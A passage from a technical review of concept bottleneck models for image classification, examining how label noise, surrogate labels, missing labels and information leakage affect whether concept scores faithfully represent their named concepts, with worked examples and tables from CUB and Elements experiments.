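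In another test on CUB, the noise depended on the crowd workers' certainty scores. The flip probability ranged from 0.1 for the most certain answers to 0.4 for the least certain.

| Model and loss | Task accuracy, no added noise | Task accuracy, noisy | Concept AUC, no added noise | Concept AUC, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, cross-entropy | 75.3% | 73.3% | 93.7% | 87.6% |
| CBM, preference loss | 80.0% | 79.3% | 95.2% | 91.3% |
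| CEM, cross-entropy | 80.0% | 70.4% | 94.6% | 83.1% |
| CEM, preference loss | 80.7% | 75.7% | 93.1% | 84.6% |

The noise lowered the CBM's AUC by 6.1 points with cross-entropy and by 3.9 with the preference loss, about a third less. For the CEM without added noise, the preference loss gave a lower AUC than cross-entropy. As in the experiments of Park and colleagues, joint training preserved task accuracy far better than it preserved concept scores.

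### When wrong labels do no harm to a linear projection

A linear probe or the concept layer of a post-hoc CBM is easier to analyse, because the activations *z* stay fixed during training. Let *c* be the true label, $\tilde c$ the label used in training and $\delta = \tilde c - c$ the error, which is +1 when a concept is falsely marked present, −1 when it is falsely marked absent and 0 when the label is correct. Schmalwasser and colleagues derive the condition under which a projection stays faithful despite such errors.

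Take a probe $\hat c_v = \sigma(v \cdot z)$, with a constant 1 appended to *z* so that one of the weights acts as the offset. For one photograph, the gradient of the cross-entropy is the prediction error times the activations, $(\hat c_v - c)\,z$. Training on the damaged labels therefore ends at weights $\tilde v$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat c_{\tilde v} - \tilde c)\,z\big] = 0.$$

The question is whether $\tilde v$ also minimises the loss on the true labels. Its gradient for that loss, after adding and subtracting $\tilde c$, is

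$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat c_{\tilde v} - c)\,z\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat c_{\tilde v} - \tilde c)\,z\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c - c)\,z\big] = \mathbb{E}[\delta z].$$

The first term in the middle is zero because training has finished. The loss is convex, so $\tilde v$ is optimal for the true labels exactly when $\mathbb{E}[\delta z] = 0$, meaning that the average product of the error and each activation is zero. The same derivation works for linear regression with squared error.

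Suppose a probe for "boat" has four training photographs and one activation, which is 1 when there is water and 0 otherwise. Two different annotators each make two mistakes:

| Photograph | Water activation | True label | Annotator A | Error of A | Annotator B | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat at sea | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Open sea | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1 |
| Boat on land | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
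| Field | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both annotators' errors average zero. The average product of the error and the water activation is (−1 + 1)/4 = 0 for annotator A and 1/4 for annotator B. Half the photographs with water show a boat, and so do half of those without it, so this probe does best on the true labels by outputting 0.5 for every photograph. Training on A's labels gives the same result, while training on B's labels gives a water detector.

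The condition is very strict when the activations encode the concept well. Suppose the network also has an activation that is 1 for every photograph with a boat and 0 otherwise. Because annotator A missed a boat, the average product of A's errors and this activation is −1/4, so A's errors no longer meet the condition. More generally, if some weighted sum of the activations equals the true label, the average product of that sum and the errors is minus the share of photographs in which the annotator missed a boat. The condition then rules out any missed boats, and because the errors must also average zero, it rules out false boats too.

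Random label flips don't strictly meet Schmalwasser and colleagues' condition for harmless errors either, although they use such flips as an example. If each label flips with probability *p*, the expected error is +*p* on photographs without the concept and −*p* on photographs with it. The error therefore depends on whether the concept is present, which the activations usually help to predict.

Random flips are harmless in a weaker sense. They change the probability that a photograph has the label "present" to

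$$p + (1-2p)\,P(c=1 \mid x).$$

If each label is flipped with probability *p* below one half, the probability that the noisy label is positive is above 0.5 exactly when the true probability is. With 25% noise, for instance, probabilities of 1 and 0 become 0.75 and 0.25. In linear regression, given enough data, the flips multiply the learned weights by 1 − 2*p* without changing their direction, so the scores move toward 0.5 but the yes-or-no decisions stay the same.

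### Surrogate labels on the Elements dataset

Systematic errors matter in practice because many post-hoc CBMs learn from surrogate labels, which come from another model and are much cheaper than human ones. CLIP can supply a label by measuring how close an image's embedding is to that of a phrase such as "black wing". Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes text prompts, can mark a concept as present when it finds a match with enough confidence. The mistakes these models make are likely to depend on what is in the image.

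Schmalwasser and colleagues measured the effect on Elements, a synthetic dataset of simple objects such as a red striped square, each with a known shape, colour and texture. They trained a small network on images of several objects, froze it, and built post-hoc CBMs that sort images of a single object into 36 classes.

They also compared two final classifiers. One learned to predict the class from the concept scores in the usual way. The other, an oracle classifier, applied the correct rule for mapping true concepts to classes. It couldn't adapt to scores that carried other information, so it could succeed only if the scores represented the concepts they were named after.

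| Source of training labels | Concept accuracy | Learned classifier | Oracle classifier | Cosine similarity to reference direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| True labels with 25% random noise | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The random-noise row is consistent with the argument about flips, since the projection matched 98% of the true labels but only 75% of the noisy labels it was trained on. Training on labels from CLIP or the image model DINOv3 left concept accuracy little better than chance. The learned classifiers' task accuracy was at least 0.99 in every row, so it did not reveal the problem.

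The Grounding DINO results show why concept accuracy isn't enough either. The detector often failed to find concepts in these images, probably because it was trained on natural photographs. Each image has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so most concepts are absent, and a projection that marks too many concepts absent can still be 85% accurate. With the projection's scores, the oracle classifier was only 4% accurate, against 3% for guessing.

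With DINOv3 the pattern is reversed, and the oracle classifier does better than expected from the concept accuracy. This could happen if the scores rank the images fairly well but the threshold is wrong.

Schmalwasser and colleagues then correlated the label errors with each activation. The correlations were substantial for all three models and close to zero for random flips. The same contrast appeared on the first 50 CUB concepts. However, the correlation was a poor way to choose between labelling models on Elements. Its average was lowest for Grounding DINO (0.142) and highest for DINOv3 (0.155), the opposite of their order under the oracle classifier. Correlation subtracts the average error, so it can't detect a model that simply misses concepts too often.

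### An accurate projection in an unexpected direction

The last column of the table is puzzling because, according to the regression argument, label flips alone should not change the direction at all. With 25% random label noise, the projection is 98% accurate but almost perpendicular to the reference direction, which comes from training on all the task images with true labels.

The training method is a more likely cause of the low similarity than the label noise. The first row uses the post-hoc CBM of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, while the row with noisy labels uses a label-free CBM, a newer design that normally learns from CLIP's similarity scores. All the rows with near-zero similarity use designs of this kind. Schmalwasser and colleagues don't explain the low similarity or report a label-free CBM trained on correct labels, which would separate the two causes.

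Two projections can also give the same scores while pointing in different directions. Suppose a learned direction has one part along the reference and another part, 50 times as long, at right angles to it. The cosine similarity is then 0.02. If the activations don't vary along the second part, it only adds the same constant to every score. Such a part can remain from the random starting weights, because each gradient descent update is a combination of training activations and can't change a component at right angles to all of them. Images of simple shapes on a white background plausibly leave many directions unused.

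If this explanation is right, cosine similarity is a poor measure of faithfulness here, and comparing the two projections' scores on test images would be more informative. Checking the explanation would take one extra training run with correct labels.

### Labels missing for some photographs

A missing label does much less harm than a wrong one, provided that the training procedure skips it. Suppose each label survives with probability ρ, regardless of the photograph. The expected gradient is then

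$$\rho\;\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat c_v - c)\,z\big],$$

which is zero at the same weights as before. Losing labels at random makes the estimate noisier without changing what the unit should learn.

Filling in missing labels as "absent" creates systematic errors. If only 30% of the "present" labels survive, a photograph that clearly shows a black wing is labeled "present" with probability 0.3. A unit that learns this probability correctly never crosses a threshold of 0.5, although it may still rank the photographs well. The assumed zeros in the knee x-ray data are missing labels filled in this way.

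Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, a different author from the Park of the noise study, removed 30% to 70% of the training concept labels on CUB at random and skipped them in the loss. The paper's own model assumes that each image belongs to one of *K* hidden types with a typical set of concepts, such as "black wings and a black body". It combines the types into

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x) \prod_j p_{kj}(x)^{c_j}\big(1-p_{kj}(x)\big)^{1-c_j},$$

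where $\pi_k(x)$ is the probability of type *k* and $p_{kj}(x)$ the probability of concept *j* within that type. For a missing label, the model leaves out the corresponding factor. Labels that remain can then inform the model about concepts whose labels are missing. The table compares the task accuracy of this model, in percent, with that of an ordinary CBM and a stochastic CBM, which describes the relations between concepts with a Gaussian distribution.

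| Concept labels removed | Ordinary CBM | Stochastic CBM | Latent class CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 69.9 | 72.4 |
| 30% | 67.4 | 69.7 | 70.9 |
| 50% | 66.6 | 69.1 | 70.8 |
| 70% | 65.3 | 67.3 | 65.6 |

The ordinary CBM lost about two points when 70% of its labels were missing, while Park and colleagues found a 24-point loss when 20% of the labels were wrong. This comparison exaggerates the difference because they trained the ordinary CBM end to end with the species labels, which supports task accuracy. The latent class model had an advantage until labels became scarce.

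These are task accuracies, which are weak evidence about the units. Park's second experiment comes closer to measuring faithfulness. It used a frozen CLIP backbone on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 143 concepts labeled by CLIP. After a user reveals the true values of 20 concepts, the test measures AUC on the others. In a CBM that treats concepts as independent, the revealed values don't affect the other predictions, so this is ordinary concept AUC. It was 0.945 with all the labels, 0.935 with 10% of them and 0.920 with 3%. The latent class model's AUC was 0.961, 0.944 and 0.933 at the same label fractions.

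AUC also changed little when the surviving labels were concentrated on fewer images instead of scattered. The independent CBM reached 0.932 when 10% of the images had every concept labelled, and 0.935 when the same number of labels was spread over all the images. However, the task was easy for both models. The backbone and the concept labels both came from CLIP models, so the frozen activations probably contained most of the information needed to reproduce the labels.

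### Concepts withheld from training

Nobody can label every concept in advance, so it would be useful if training on some concepts made others easier to predict. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this on CUB by training a CEM on 28 randomly chosen concepts out of the usual 112. They then fitted linear probes (logistic regressions) on its bottleneck to predict the remaining 84. The probes reached a mean accuracy of 94.3%.

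Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared the CEM with a hybrid CBM, which has a neuron for each labeled concept plus extra neurons without labels. Probes on the hybrid's bottleneck, which was the same size as the CEM's, reached 91.8%. They conclude that the CEM learns representations that are more interpretable and better for predicting new concepts.

The probes were trained on labels for the 84 concepts, although the network was not. The experiment therefore shows how much a bottleneck retains about concepts it was not trained on, but not that a concept can be recovered without labels.

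Species recognition could also account for much of the result. Each of the 28 concepts had a vector of 16 numbers, so the probes took 448 numbers per photograph as input, which is enough to memorise labels for 200 species. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues observed that the CEM places birds of the same species close together. By the lookup calculation, 75% species accuracy would give a concept accuracy of about 95%. A control with invented attributes would show how much of the 94.3% depends on the concepts' visual content.

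### Giving both methods the same damaged labels

None of these studies trains bottleneck neurons and standalone linear probes on the same corrupted human labels. The closest results are 98% for a frozen projection with 25% random label noise on Elements and 91.6% for a CBM with 20% of labels flipped on CUB. Elements has simple synthetic shapes while CUB has 200 bird species, so the gap is weak evidence about which method tolerates label noise better.

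When labels are plentiful, linear probes probably resist random flips better than networks that adjust all their weights. A probe trained on far more photographs than it has activations can't memorise individual mistakes, while such a network often can. The probe loses this advantage when there are few photographs. The probes of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues separated their few training images perfectly, so they could probably have fitted flipped labels just as well.

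Systematic labeling errors could harm a CBM more than a linear probe. A frozen backbone may not clearly represent whatever misled the annotator, and then a linear probe can't reproduce the error. Training a CBM on the same labels pushes the backbone to represent the misleading feature.

The controlled experiment described earlier could test both expectations if all its units learned from the same damaged labels and the test labels stayed clean. Testing language models would require a separate version of the experiment. Park and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to CBMs built on language models, but note that the field still lacks established text datasets with concept annotations.

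## Class information carried by concept scores

Suppose crows and grackles both have black wings, and a CBM's "black wing" unit outputs 0.7 for every crow and 0.9 for every grackle. Concept accuracy is 100%, but because of this leakage the CBM's final classifier can tell the two species apart with a threshold of 0.8.

Such a difference can arise even in a well-calibrated unit. If branches hide crows' wings more often than grackles' wings, the unit should be less certain about crows on average. But the final classifier can use the difference whatever its cause, and concept accuracy doesn't measure it.

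### Task leakage and inter-concept leakage

The formal definitions use mutual information *I* and entropy *H*, which measures uncertainty in bits. With two equally common species, $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. The "black wing" label is the same for both, so it carries 0 bits of information about the species, while the score carries the full 1 bit.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, separates two kinds of leakage. Let $C_i$ be the label for concept *i*, $\hat C_i$ the model's score for it and *Y* the species. Task leakage means that the score reveals more about the species than the label does:

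$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y).$$

Inter-concept leakage means that the score reveals more about some other concept *j* than the label does:

$$I(\hat C_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j).$$

If grackles are labeled as long-tailed and crows are not, the "black wing" score in the example also carries information about the tail label, so it leaks in both ways.

Espinosa Zarlenga traces the idea of leakage to two papers from 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues examined saliency maps, which mark the pixels that influence an output, and found that a concept predictor can be accurate even when it relies on features other than those of its concept. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that when the scores are probabilities or raw values, the final classifier can exploit the information they carry about other concepts or the task. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) notes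 that Mahinpei and colleagues also found weaker leakage when the scores were zeros and ones.

A toy experiment shows how training produces leakage. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained CBMs on a task with two yes-or-no concepts, where the right answer is "yes" if at least one concept is present. In an independently trained model that passes on only zeros and ones, the first concept's scores clustered near 0 and 1, like the labels. In a jointly trained model, the scores also varied with the second concept and with the answer. When they cut the weight on the concept loss to a hundredth, the distribution of the first concept's scores looked more like the answer's than the concept's.

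### Comparing the score's information with the label's

Parisini and colleagues turned the definition of task leakage into a number for each concept:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

The concepts-task leakage score is the average of this quantity over the concepts. A companion score does the same for pairs of concepts, comparing the mutual information between two predicted scores with that between the two labels. Task leakage could be large on CUB. Identifying one of 200 equally common species takes about 7.6 bits, and a class-level label present in a fifth of the species supplies only 0.72 bits, while a finely graded score could in principle supply all 7.6.

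To show that ordinary metrics miss leakage, Parisini and colleagues looked for pairs of models with the same scores on those metrics. On a dataset of rendered 3D shapes, two CBMs that differed only in the weight of the concept loss both reached 100% concept and task accuracy. The researchers then fed the true concept values to both final classifiers. One did as well as a classifier trained on true concepts. The other was 67 percentage points less accurate because it had learned to depend on information that the true values lack. Both leakage scores were higher for the second model.

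Across CBMs trained on CUB, the concepts-task score correlated at 0.72 with this kind of shortfall. An older measure, which trains a small network for every pair of concepts, correlated at 0.44 and also indicated leakage in models that should have none. Stronger concept supervision reduced leakage but never removed it, and it helped less in CBMs that pass raw scores to the final classifier than in those that pass probabilities.

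The concepts-task score, however, considers one concept at a time, so it can miss species information that only a combination of scores reveals. It can also be zero for a unit that leaks. Suppose that of four equally common species, the first two have black wings, and an inaccurate "black wing" unit is on for the first and third. The label and the unit each supply 1 bit about the species, so their difference is zero, even though the unit's bit is unrelated to black wings.

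### Conditioning on the true concepts

A measure that catches the bad unit asks how much the scores *add* once the true concepts are known:

$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c).$$

For the bad unit this is 1 bit, because the label narrows the bird down to two species and the unit settles which. The two approaches are related by

$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = I(y; \hat c) - I(y; c) + I(y; c \mid \hat c),$$

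so the difference used by Parisini and colleagues leaves out the last term, which is large when a score has lost information about its own concept.

Makonnen and colleagues estimate the conditional measure with two classifiers:

1. Train a classifier to predict the species from the true concepts. On test images, the average of −log(probability given to the right species) estimates $H(y \mid c)$.
2. Train another classifier on the true concepts and the model's scores together, which gives an estimate of $H(y \mid \hat c, c)$ in the same way.
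3. Subtract the second estimate from the first.

Makonnen and colleagues tested the method mainly on synthetic data, where they could set how much information leaked. In nearly all configurations, the estimate fell as they reduced the leakage, but how smoothly depended on the type of classifier. Gradient-boosted trees were the most reliable. Because the estimate uses logarithms of probabilities, overconfident classifiers distort it, so they recalibrated the classifiers first. A few estimates were still negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. An estimate is negative when the classifier with more inputs predicts the test images worse than the one with fewer.

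*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 2024) had already proposed the same quantity, but estimates it with decision trees, which also show where the leakage occurs. The method first grows a tree on the true yes-or-no concepts. At each leaf, it checks whether the graded scores of the concepts used on the way there can split the remaining examples further. Any reduction in uncertainty about the class counts as leakage. The extra splits must respect the original tree's minimum group size, so they can't arise merely because the new tree allows smaller groups. For the crow and the grackle, the first tree would stop at "black wings: yes", and a further split at 0.8 would gain one bit.

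Conditioning on the true concepts fails on CUB because the class-level concept labels already identify the species, which makes $H(y \mid c)$ zero. The scores can't add any information about the species, so measured leakage is zero even if every score encodes the species. The measure needs instance-level labels or a task that the concepts don't fully determine.

All of these measures count species cues as leakage, but they also count legitimate detail about the concept, such as how bright a yellow belly is.

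### Predicting the answer from weakly related concepts

Debole and colleagues approach the problem through concepts that should be nearly useless for the task. Their score, called LEAK, takes four steps:

1. Sort the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the task label, weakest first.
2. For each number ℓ from 1 to *k*, train two linear classifiers to predict the task label from the first ℓ concepts, one using the true labels and one using the model's scores.
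3. Subtract the F1 of the classifier trained on true labels from that of the classifier trained on scores, and replace negative gaps with zero.
4. Average the gaps and divide by the largest value that the average could have taken.

Suppose there are two concepts. Predicting the class from the true concept labels gives an F1 of 0.5 with the weaker concept alone and 1 with both, while using the model's scores gives 0.9 and 1. The gaps are 0.4 and 0, which average 0.2. If the model's scores had given an F1 of 1 in both cases, the average gap would have been 0.25, so LEAK is 0.2/0.25 = 0.8. Debole and colleagues extended earlier tests that used only concepts known to be irrelevant. Many datasets lack such concepts.

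LEAK measures how useful the scores are for the task, so it misses inter-concept leakage that doesn't help predict the answer. It also becomes less able to detect leakage as ℓ grows, because once the true labels predict the answer perfectly, no gap can appear, however much the scores leak. Eight yes-or-no concepts can in principle distinguish 256 species, so with class-level labels on CUB, the true labels may predict the species perfectly using far fewer than the 112 concepts. The classifiers are also linear, so they miss information that only a nonlinear function could extract.

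### Retraining with shuffled concept labels

A more drastic test retrains the model on shuffled concept labels. Each training photograph keeps its own species label but gets the concept labels of another photograph chosen at random. The most accurate prediction the "black wing" neuron can then make is the share of training photographs labelled as having black wings, whichever photograph it is given. If the retrained CBM still recognises species well, its concept scores must hold information that did not come from the concept labels.

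The outcome should depend on the training scheme. Joint training lets the species loss shape the scores, so a jointly trained CBM may lose little accuracy. In independent training, the final classifier learns from the shuffled labels and should perform near chance. The result of sequential training is harder to predict, because the scores would stay close to a constant but still differ slightly between photographs, and the final classifier might amplify those differences.

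How the researcher shuffles the labels matters. If whole rows are swapped between species, so that every crow gets the cardinal's labels and every cardinal gets a third species' labels, the labels still identify the species. Even a model that passes only zeros and ones could then classify species accurately with concepts that are all wrong.

The test shows how much extra class information a design's concept scores can carry when the concept labels are worthless. It doesn't measure how much they carry when the labels are good, and extra information then improves the model's class predictions less.

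### Passing only zeros and ones

The obvious remedy is to round the scores before they reach the final classifier. Park's latent class CBM gives its final classifier only zeros and ones, and Park reports no leakage in experiments. However, the model draws these values at random from its predicted probabilities and averages the resulting predictions, so a little class information could still leak in principle. For the crows and grackles, the "black wing" input would be 0 in 30% of the draws for a crow and 10% for a grackle. A classifier that had learned these rates would give "crow" a probability of 0.75 after a 0 and about 0.44 after a 1. Averaged over the draws, "crow" would get 0.53 for a crow and 0.47 for a grackle, so the correct species would still get the higher probability for both birds. Park's training discourages this leakage because it also trains the classifier on the true concept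 labels, where black-winged birds never produce a 0.

On CUB, rounding concept probabilities to zero or one makes little difference. In Park's experiments, an ordinary CBM that passes probabilities to its final classifier reached 67.5% species accuracy, and one that passes zeros and ones reached 67.3%. Correct yes-or-no answers are already enough to identify the species, so the probabilities add little.

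### Why random projections can replace concepts

The final classifier learns whatever combination of scores predicts the species, regardless of what the scores are named. If the scores preserve enough of the information in the backbone's activations, the classifier can recover it. This explains the result mentioned at the start, that post-hoc CBMs do about as well with random directions as with concept directions.

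Take a backbone with three activations in which the third always equals the sum of the first two, so $a_3 = a_1 + a_2$. Someone makes up two projections and calls them "black wing" and "yellow belly":

$$s_1 = 2a_1 - a_2 + a_3 = 3a_1, \qquad s_2 = a_2 + a_3 = a_1 + 2a_2.$$

The concept names mean nothing, but the two scores determine all three activations, since $a_1 = s_1/3$, $a_2 = (s_2 - s_1/3)/2$, and the third activation is $a_1 + a_2$. A classifier that takes only the two scores can therefore give exactly the same answers as the original network.

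Schmalwasser and colleagues prove the general case under three assumptions. The activations *a* lie in a linear space with *m* dimensions, so that $a = Uz$ for a fixed matrix *U* and *m* numbers *z*. The original network ends in a linear layer with weights *W*. The *K* scores are $c = \sigma(Pa)$, where *P* contains random numbers from a normal distribution, σ is any function that can be inverted, and *K* is at least *m*. Inverting σ gives

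$$\sigma^{-1}(c) = Pa = (PU)\,z.$$

The matrix *PU* has *K* rows and *m* columns. Since *P* is random, these columns are linearly independent with probability 1, so the pseudoinverse $(PU)^{\dagger}$ recovers *z*, and multiplying by *U* recovers *a*. The final classifier

$$h(c) = \text{softmax}\big(W\,U\,(PU)^{\dagger}\,\sigma^{-1}(c)\big)$$

then matches the original network on every image. In a typical post-hoc CBM the scores are plain projections, without σ. In that case *h* is just a linear classifier with a particular set of weights, so ordinary training could find it.

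The number of scores, *K*, has to match the number of dimensions the activations use, which may be far smaller than the number of activations per input. Real activations don't fill an exact linear space. If they lie near a curved surface with *m* dimensions, then by a known theorem random projections still preserve the distances between them, provided that *K* grows in proportion to *m* and to the logarithm of the number of activations per input. Recovering the activations from the scores may then take a nonlinear classifier.

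Schmalwasser and colleagues compared random directions with concept directions on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, using a frozen CLIP backbone. They built post-hoc CBMs from increasing numbers of fixed random projections and trained only the final classifier. As they added projections, the error in reconstructing the activations shrank and task accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck.

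Task accuracy is therefore no evidence that the linear probes in a post-hoc CBM detect their concepts. The 58.8% that Yuksekgonul and colleagues reached on CUB can be judged only against the accuracy obtained with the same number of random directions, and at most the difference can be credited to the concepts. Forcing the final classifier to use few scores per class makes the explanation easier to read, and it also makes reconstruction harder, because undoing a random projection generally takes many scores at once.

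Leakage is harmless in a standalone probe because the network's answer doesn't depend on the probe's score. It becomes a problem only when someone builds a bottleneck out of probes.

### How much of the answer passes through the scores

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* uses the logistic regressions mentioned earlier to measure how accurately the species can be predicted from a trained model's concept scores alone, both as graded scores and after rounding to yes or no. The bypass gap is the model's own task accuracy minus the accuracy recovered from the graded scores. A large gap means the model bases its answer partly on information that isn't in the concept scores a user would inspect. The table gives accuracies in percent and gaps in percentage points.

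| Model and labels | Model's own accuracy | From graded scores | From rounded scores | Bypass gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, class-level | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 7.2 |
| CBM, class-level | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 3.6 |
| CEM, instance-level | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 15.3 |
| CBM, instance-level | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 | 1.0 |

The final classifier of an ordinary CBM receives only the concept scores, so unlike the CEM's, it can't bypass them. The CBM's gap of 3.6 points more likely reflects a difference in training, since its own classifier was trained together with the backbone, while the logistic regression was fitted to scores from the finished model. The CEM was also trained jointly, so a similar effect could account for part of its 7.2-point gap.

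Using logistic regression on both the scores and the internal vectors gives a cleaner comparison for the CEM. The vectors yielded 5.3 points more than the scores with class-level labels and 16.3 points more with instance-level labels. The species information missing from the scores is thus in the vectors, and a person who looks only at a CEM's concept probabilities misses part of what determined the answer.

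With class-level labels, rounding the concept scores barely lowers species accuracy. The labels that the scores imitate are themselves a code for the species, so the small drop does not rule out hidden information in the gradations. With instance-level labels, rounding lowers accuracy by 5.1 points for the CBM and 13.4 for the CEM, so there the gradations do carry species information. The CBM's rounded scores still support 52.1% accuracy, compared with 37.5% for the workers' own yes-or-no answers, so the predicted concepts identify the species better than the annotations the model learned from.

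### Where the class information comes from

The audit's second experiment changed one design choice at a time to test which ones let species information into the scores. The main choice was the receptive field, the part of the photograph that can influence a feature. In a ResNet50 it covers most or all of the image, so a "black wing" score can depend on the head or the background. BagNet-33 is a similar network, but each of its features depends on a patch of only 33 by 33 pixels. For each concept, the model scores every patch and keeps the highest score.

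All versions computed concept scores as the cosine similarity between image features and a learned concept vector. Most were trained on concept labels alone, and a linear classifier then predicted the species from the frozen scores. The figures are percentages for class-level labels.

| Backbone | Features for each concept | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
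| ResNet50 | Separate | Concepts only | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| BagNet-33 | Separate | Concepts only | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| BagNet-17 | Separate | Concepts only | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| BagNet-9 | Separate | Concepts only | 76.2 | 15.9 |
| ResNet50 | Shared | Concepts only | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| BagNet-33 | Shared | Concepts only | 77.2 | 20.6 |
| BagNet-33 | Separate | Concepts and species | 70.6 | 55.0 |

The accuracy of predicting species from concept scores fell from 72% with ResNet50 to 43% with BagNet-33, and fell further with smaller patches. According to the audit, most of the species information in the ResNet50 scores came from outside a local patch.

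The first four rows alone don't establish this conclusion, though it is plausible. Concept accuracy falls along with species accuracy, and the two are bound to be linked when the labels identify the species. Some of the drop in species accuracy could therefore occur only because the BagNets predict the labels less well. The BagNets may also be weaker networks in general, and according to the audit, swapping the backbone may change more than the receptive field.

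Comparing rows with similar concept accuracy partly avoids this difficulty. BagNet-17 with separate features matches 84.0% of the labels and ResNet50 with shared features matches 82.5%, yet the species can be identified from the ResNet50 scores twice as often. The two versions differ in more than one way, so the comparison isn't decisive, but it suggests that a wide view of the photograph adds species information beyond what better concept predictions provide.

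The joint-training row is the most convincing because the two accuracies move in opposite directions. When BagNet-33 also trained on the species loss, the species accuracy recoverable from its concept scores rose from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%, which is lower than always answering "absent" would score. Concept AUC also fell, from 83.2% to 72.4%, so a badly placed threshold can't fully explain the drop. The audit tried joint training on only one backbone, so the size of the effect on others is unknown.

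A separate experiment concerns the length of the feature vector. A standard CBM scores concept *i* with a dot product,

$$s_i = w_i \cdot z = \lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert \cos\theta_i,$$

where θ is the angle between the activations *z* and the concept's weights $w_i$. Longer activation vectors push many scores to the extremes at once, whatever their direction. When the audit fixed both lengths at 1, concept accuracy barely changed, from 82.8% to 81.6%, but task accuracy collapsed from 39.8% to 3.4%. The audit takes this as a sign that length carries species information. There is a duller possibility. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, and the sigmoid turns that range into probabilities between 0.27 and 0.73, which may give the final classifier too little variation to work with. Both concept accuracies are also close to the 80% of a constant "absent", so this was a weak model to begin with.

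### The case for allowing leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, the lead author of the CEM paper, argues that researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. A CBM without leakage can be no more accurate than its concepts allow. It needs a complete concept set, one for which the photograph has nothing to add about the species once the concepts are known:

$$I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0.$$

Real concept sets rarely meet this condition. A model can't reliably recognise reptiles if nobody labelled "scales", and nobody can list in advance every concept a future task might need. The missing information then has to reach the final classifier by some other route, or the model will be too inaccurate to use.

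Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if each concept's representation splits into a part $\bar C_i$ that stands for the concept and a remainder $R_i$, and two conditions hold. First, the remainders $R$ must together supply what the concepts leave out, so that $I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$. Second, each concept's information about the species must stay in its own part, so that a person who corrects the concept also corrects that information. An added training term encourages both. It computes the species loss with the true concepts in place of the predicted ones, which trains the final classifier to use the true values together with whatever else it receives.

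The main demonstration uses CUB with only 22 concepts. An independently trained CBM had a species accuracy of 47.6%, compared with 73.3% for a hybrid CBM with the extra training term and 500 additional neurons. Their concept AUCs were almost the same, at 93.9% and 93.7%. Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five inputs with the most weight for each species and found that the two models shared 4.3 of them on average. Two independently trained CBMs that differed only in their random starting values shared 4.5, while a hybrid trained without the extra term shared only 2.0 with the independently trained CBM.

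The overlap in weights is weaker evidence than it looks, because a list of the top five leaves out the combined effect of 500 small weights. The additional neurons must determine many predictions, or accuracy wouldn't have risen by 26 points. Someone who reads only the five largest contributions would get a familiar explanation for predictions that partly depend on the additional neurons.

The hybrid design does, however, have an advantage for the faithfulness of individual units. In an ordinary CBM, any extra species information has to be carried by the neurons named after concepts. The hybrid can carry it in unnamed neurons instead, and its nearly unchanged concept AUC is consistent with the named neurons staying about as accurate as before. Leakage through the unnamed neurons makes the explanation incomplete but doesn't change what "black wing" means.

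Parisini and colleagues describe a case where extra information in a concept score would still be dangerous. Suppose a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade, and the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the model learns to encode signs of spread in its "tumour grade" score, a doctor who corrects the grade unknowingly overwrites that information too, and the recommendation changes for reasons unrelated to the grade.

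According to the audit, some leakage can be benign and CUB is among the datasets with incomplete concepts, but researchers need to know where the extra information comes from before they call leakage benign or credit a model's accuracy to its concepts. A "yellow belly" score that also records how bright the yellow is can raise task accuracy as much as one that responds to the shape of the head, but only the first still describes the belly.

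## Whether a concept score depends on visible evidence for the concept

A "yellow belly" unit can match the labels without using the belly if some other part of the bird predicts the label equally well. For example, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) report in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* that a CBM assigned "grey forehead" a probability of 86.4% in one photograph, and still assigned it 82.7% after they removed the bird's head from the picture.

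Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, work out how accurate such a unit can be. Suppose a model predicts some other concepts perfectly, and *s* of them give clues about the belly, as "yellow breast" does. Each clue appears in at least a share β of photographs and is right about the belly in at least a share 1 − α of those. A predictor that uses only the clues then has an error of at most

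$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s.$$

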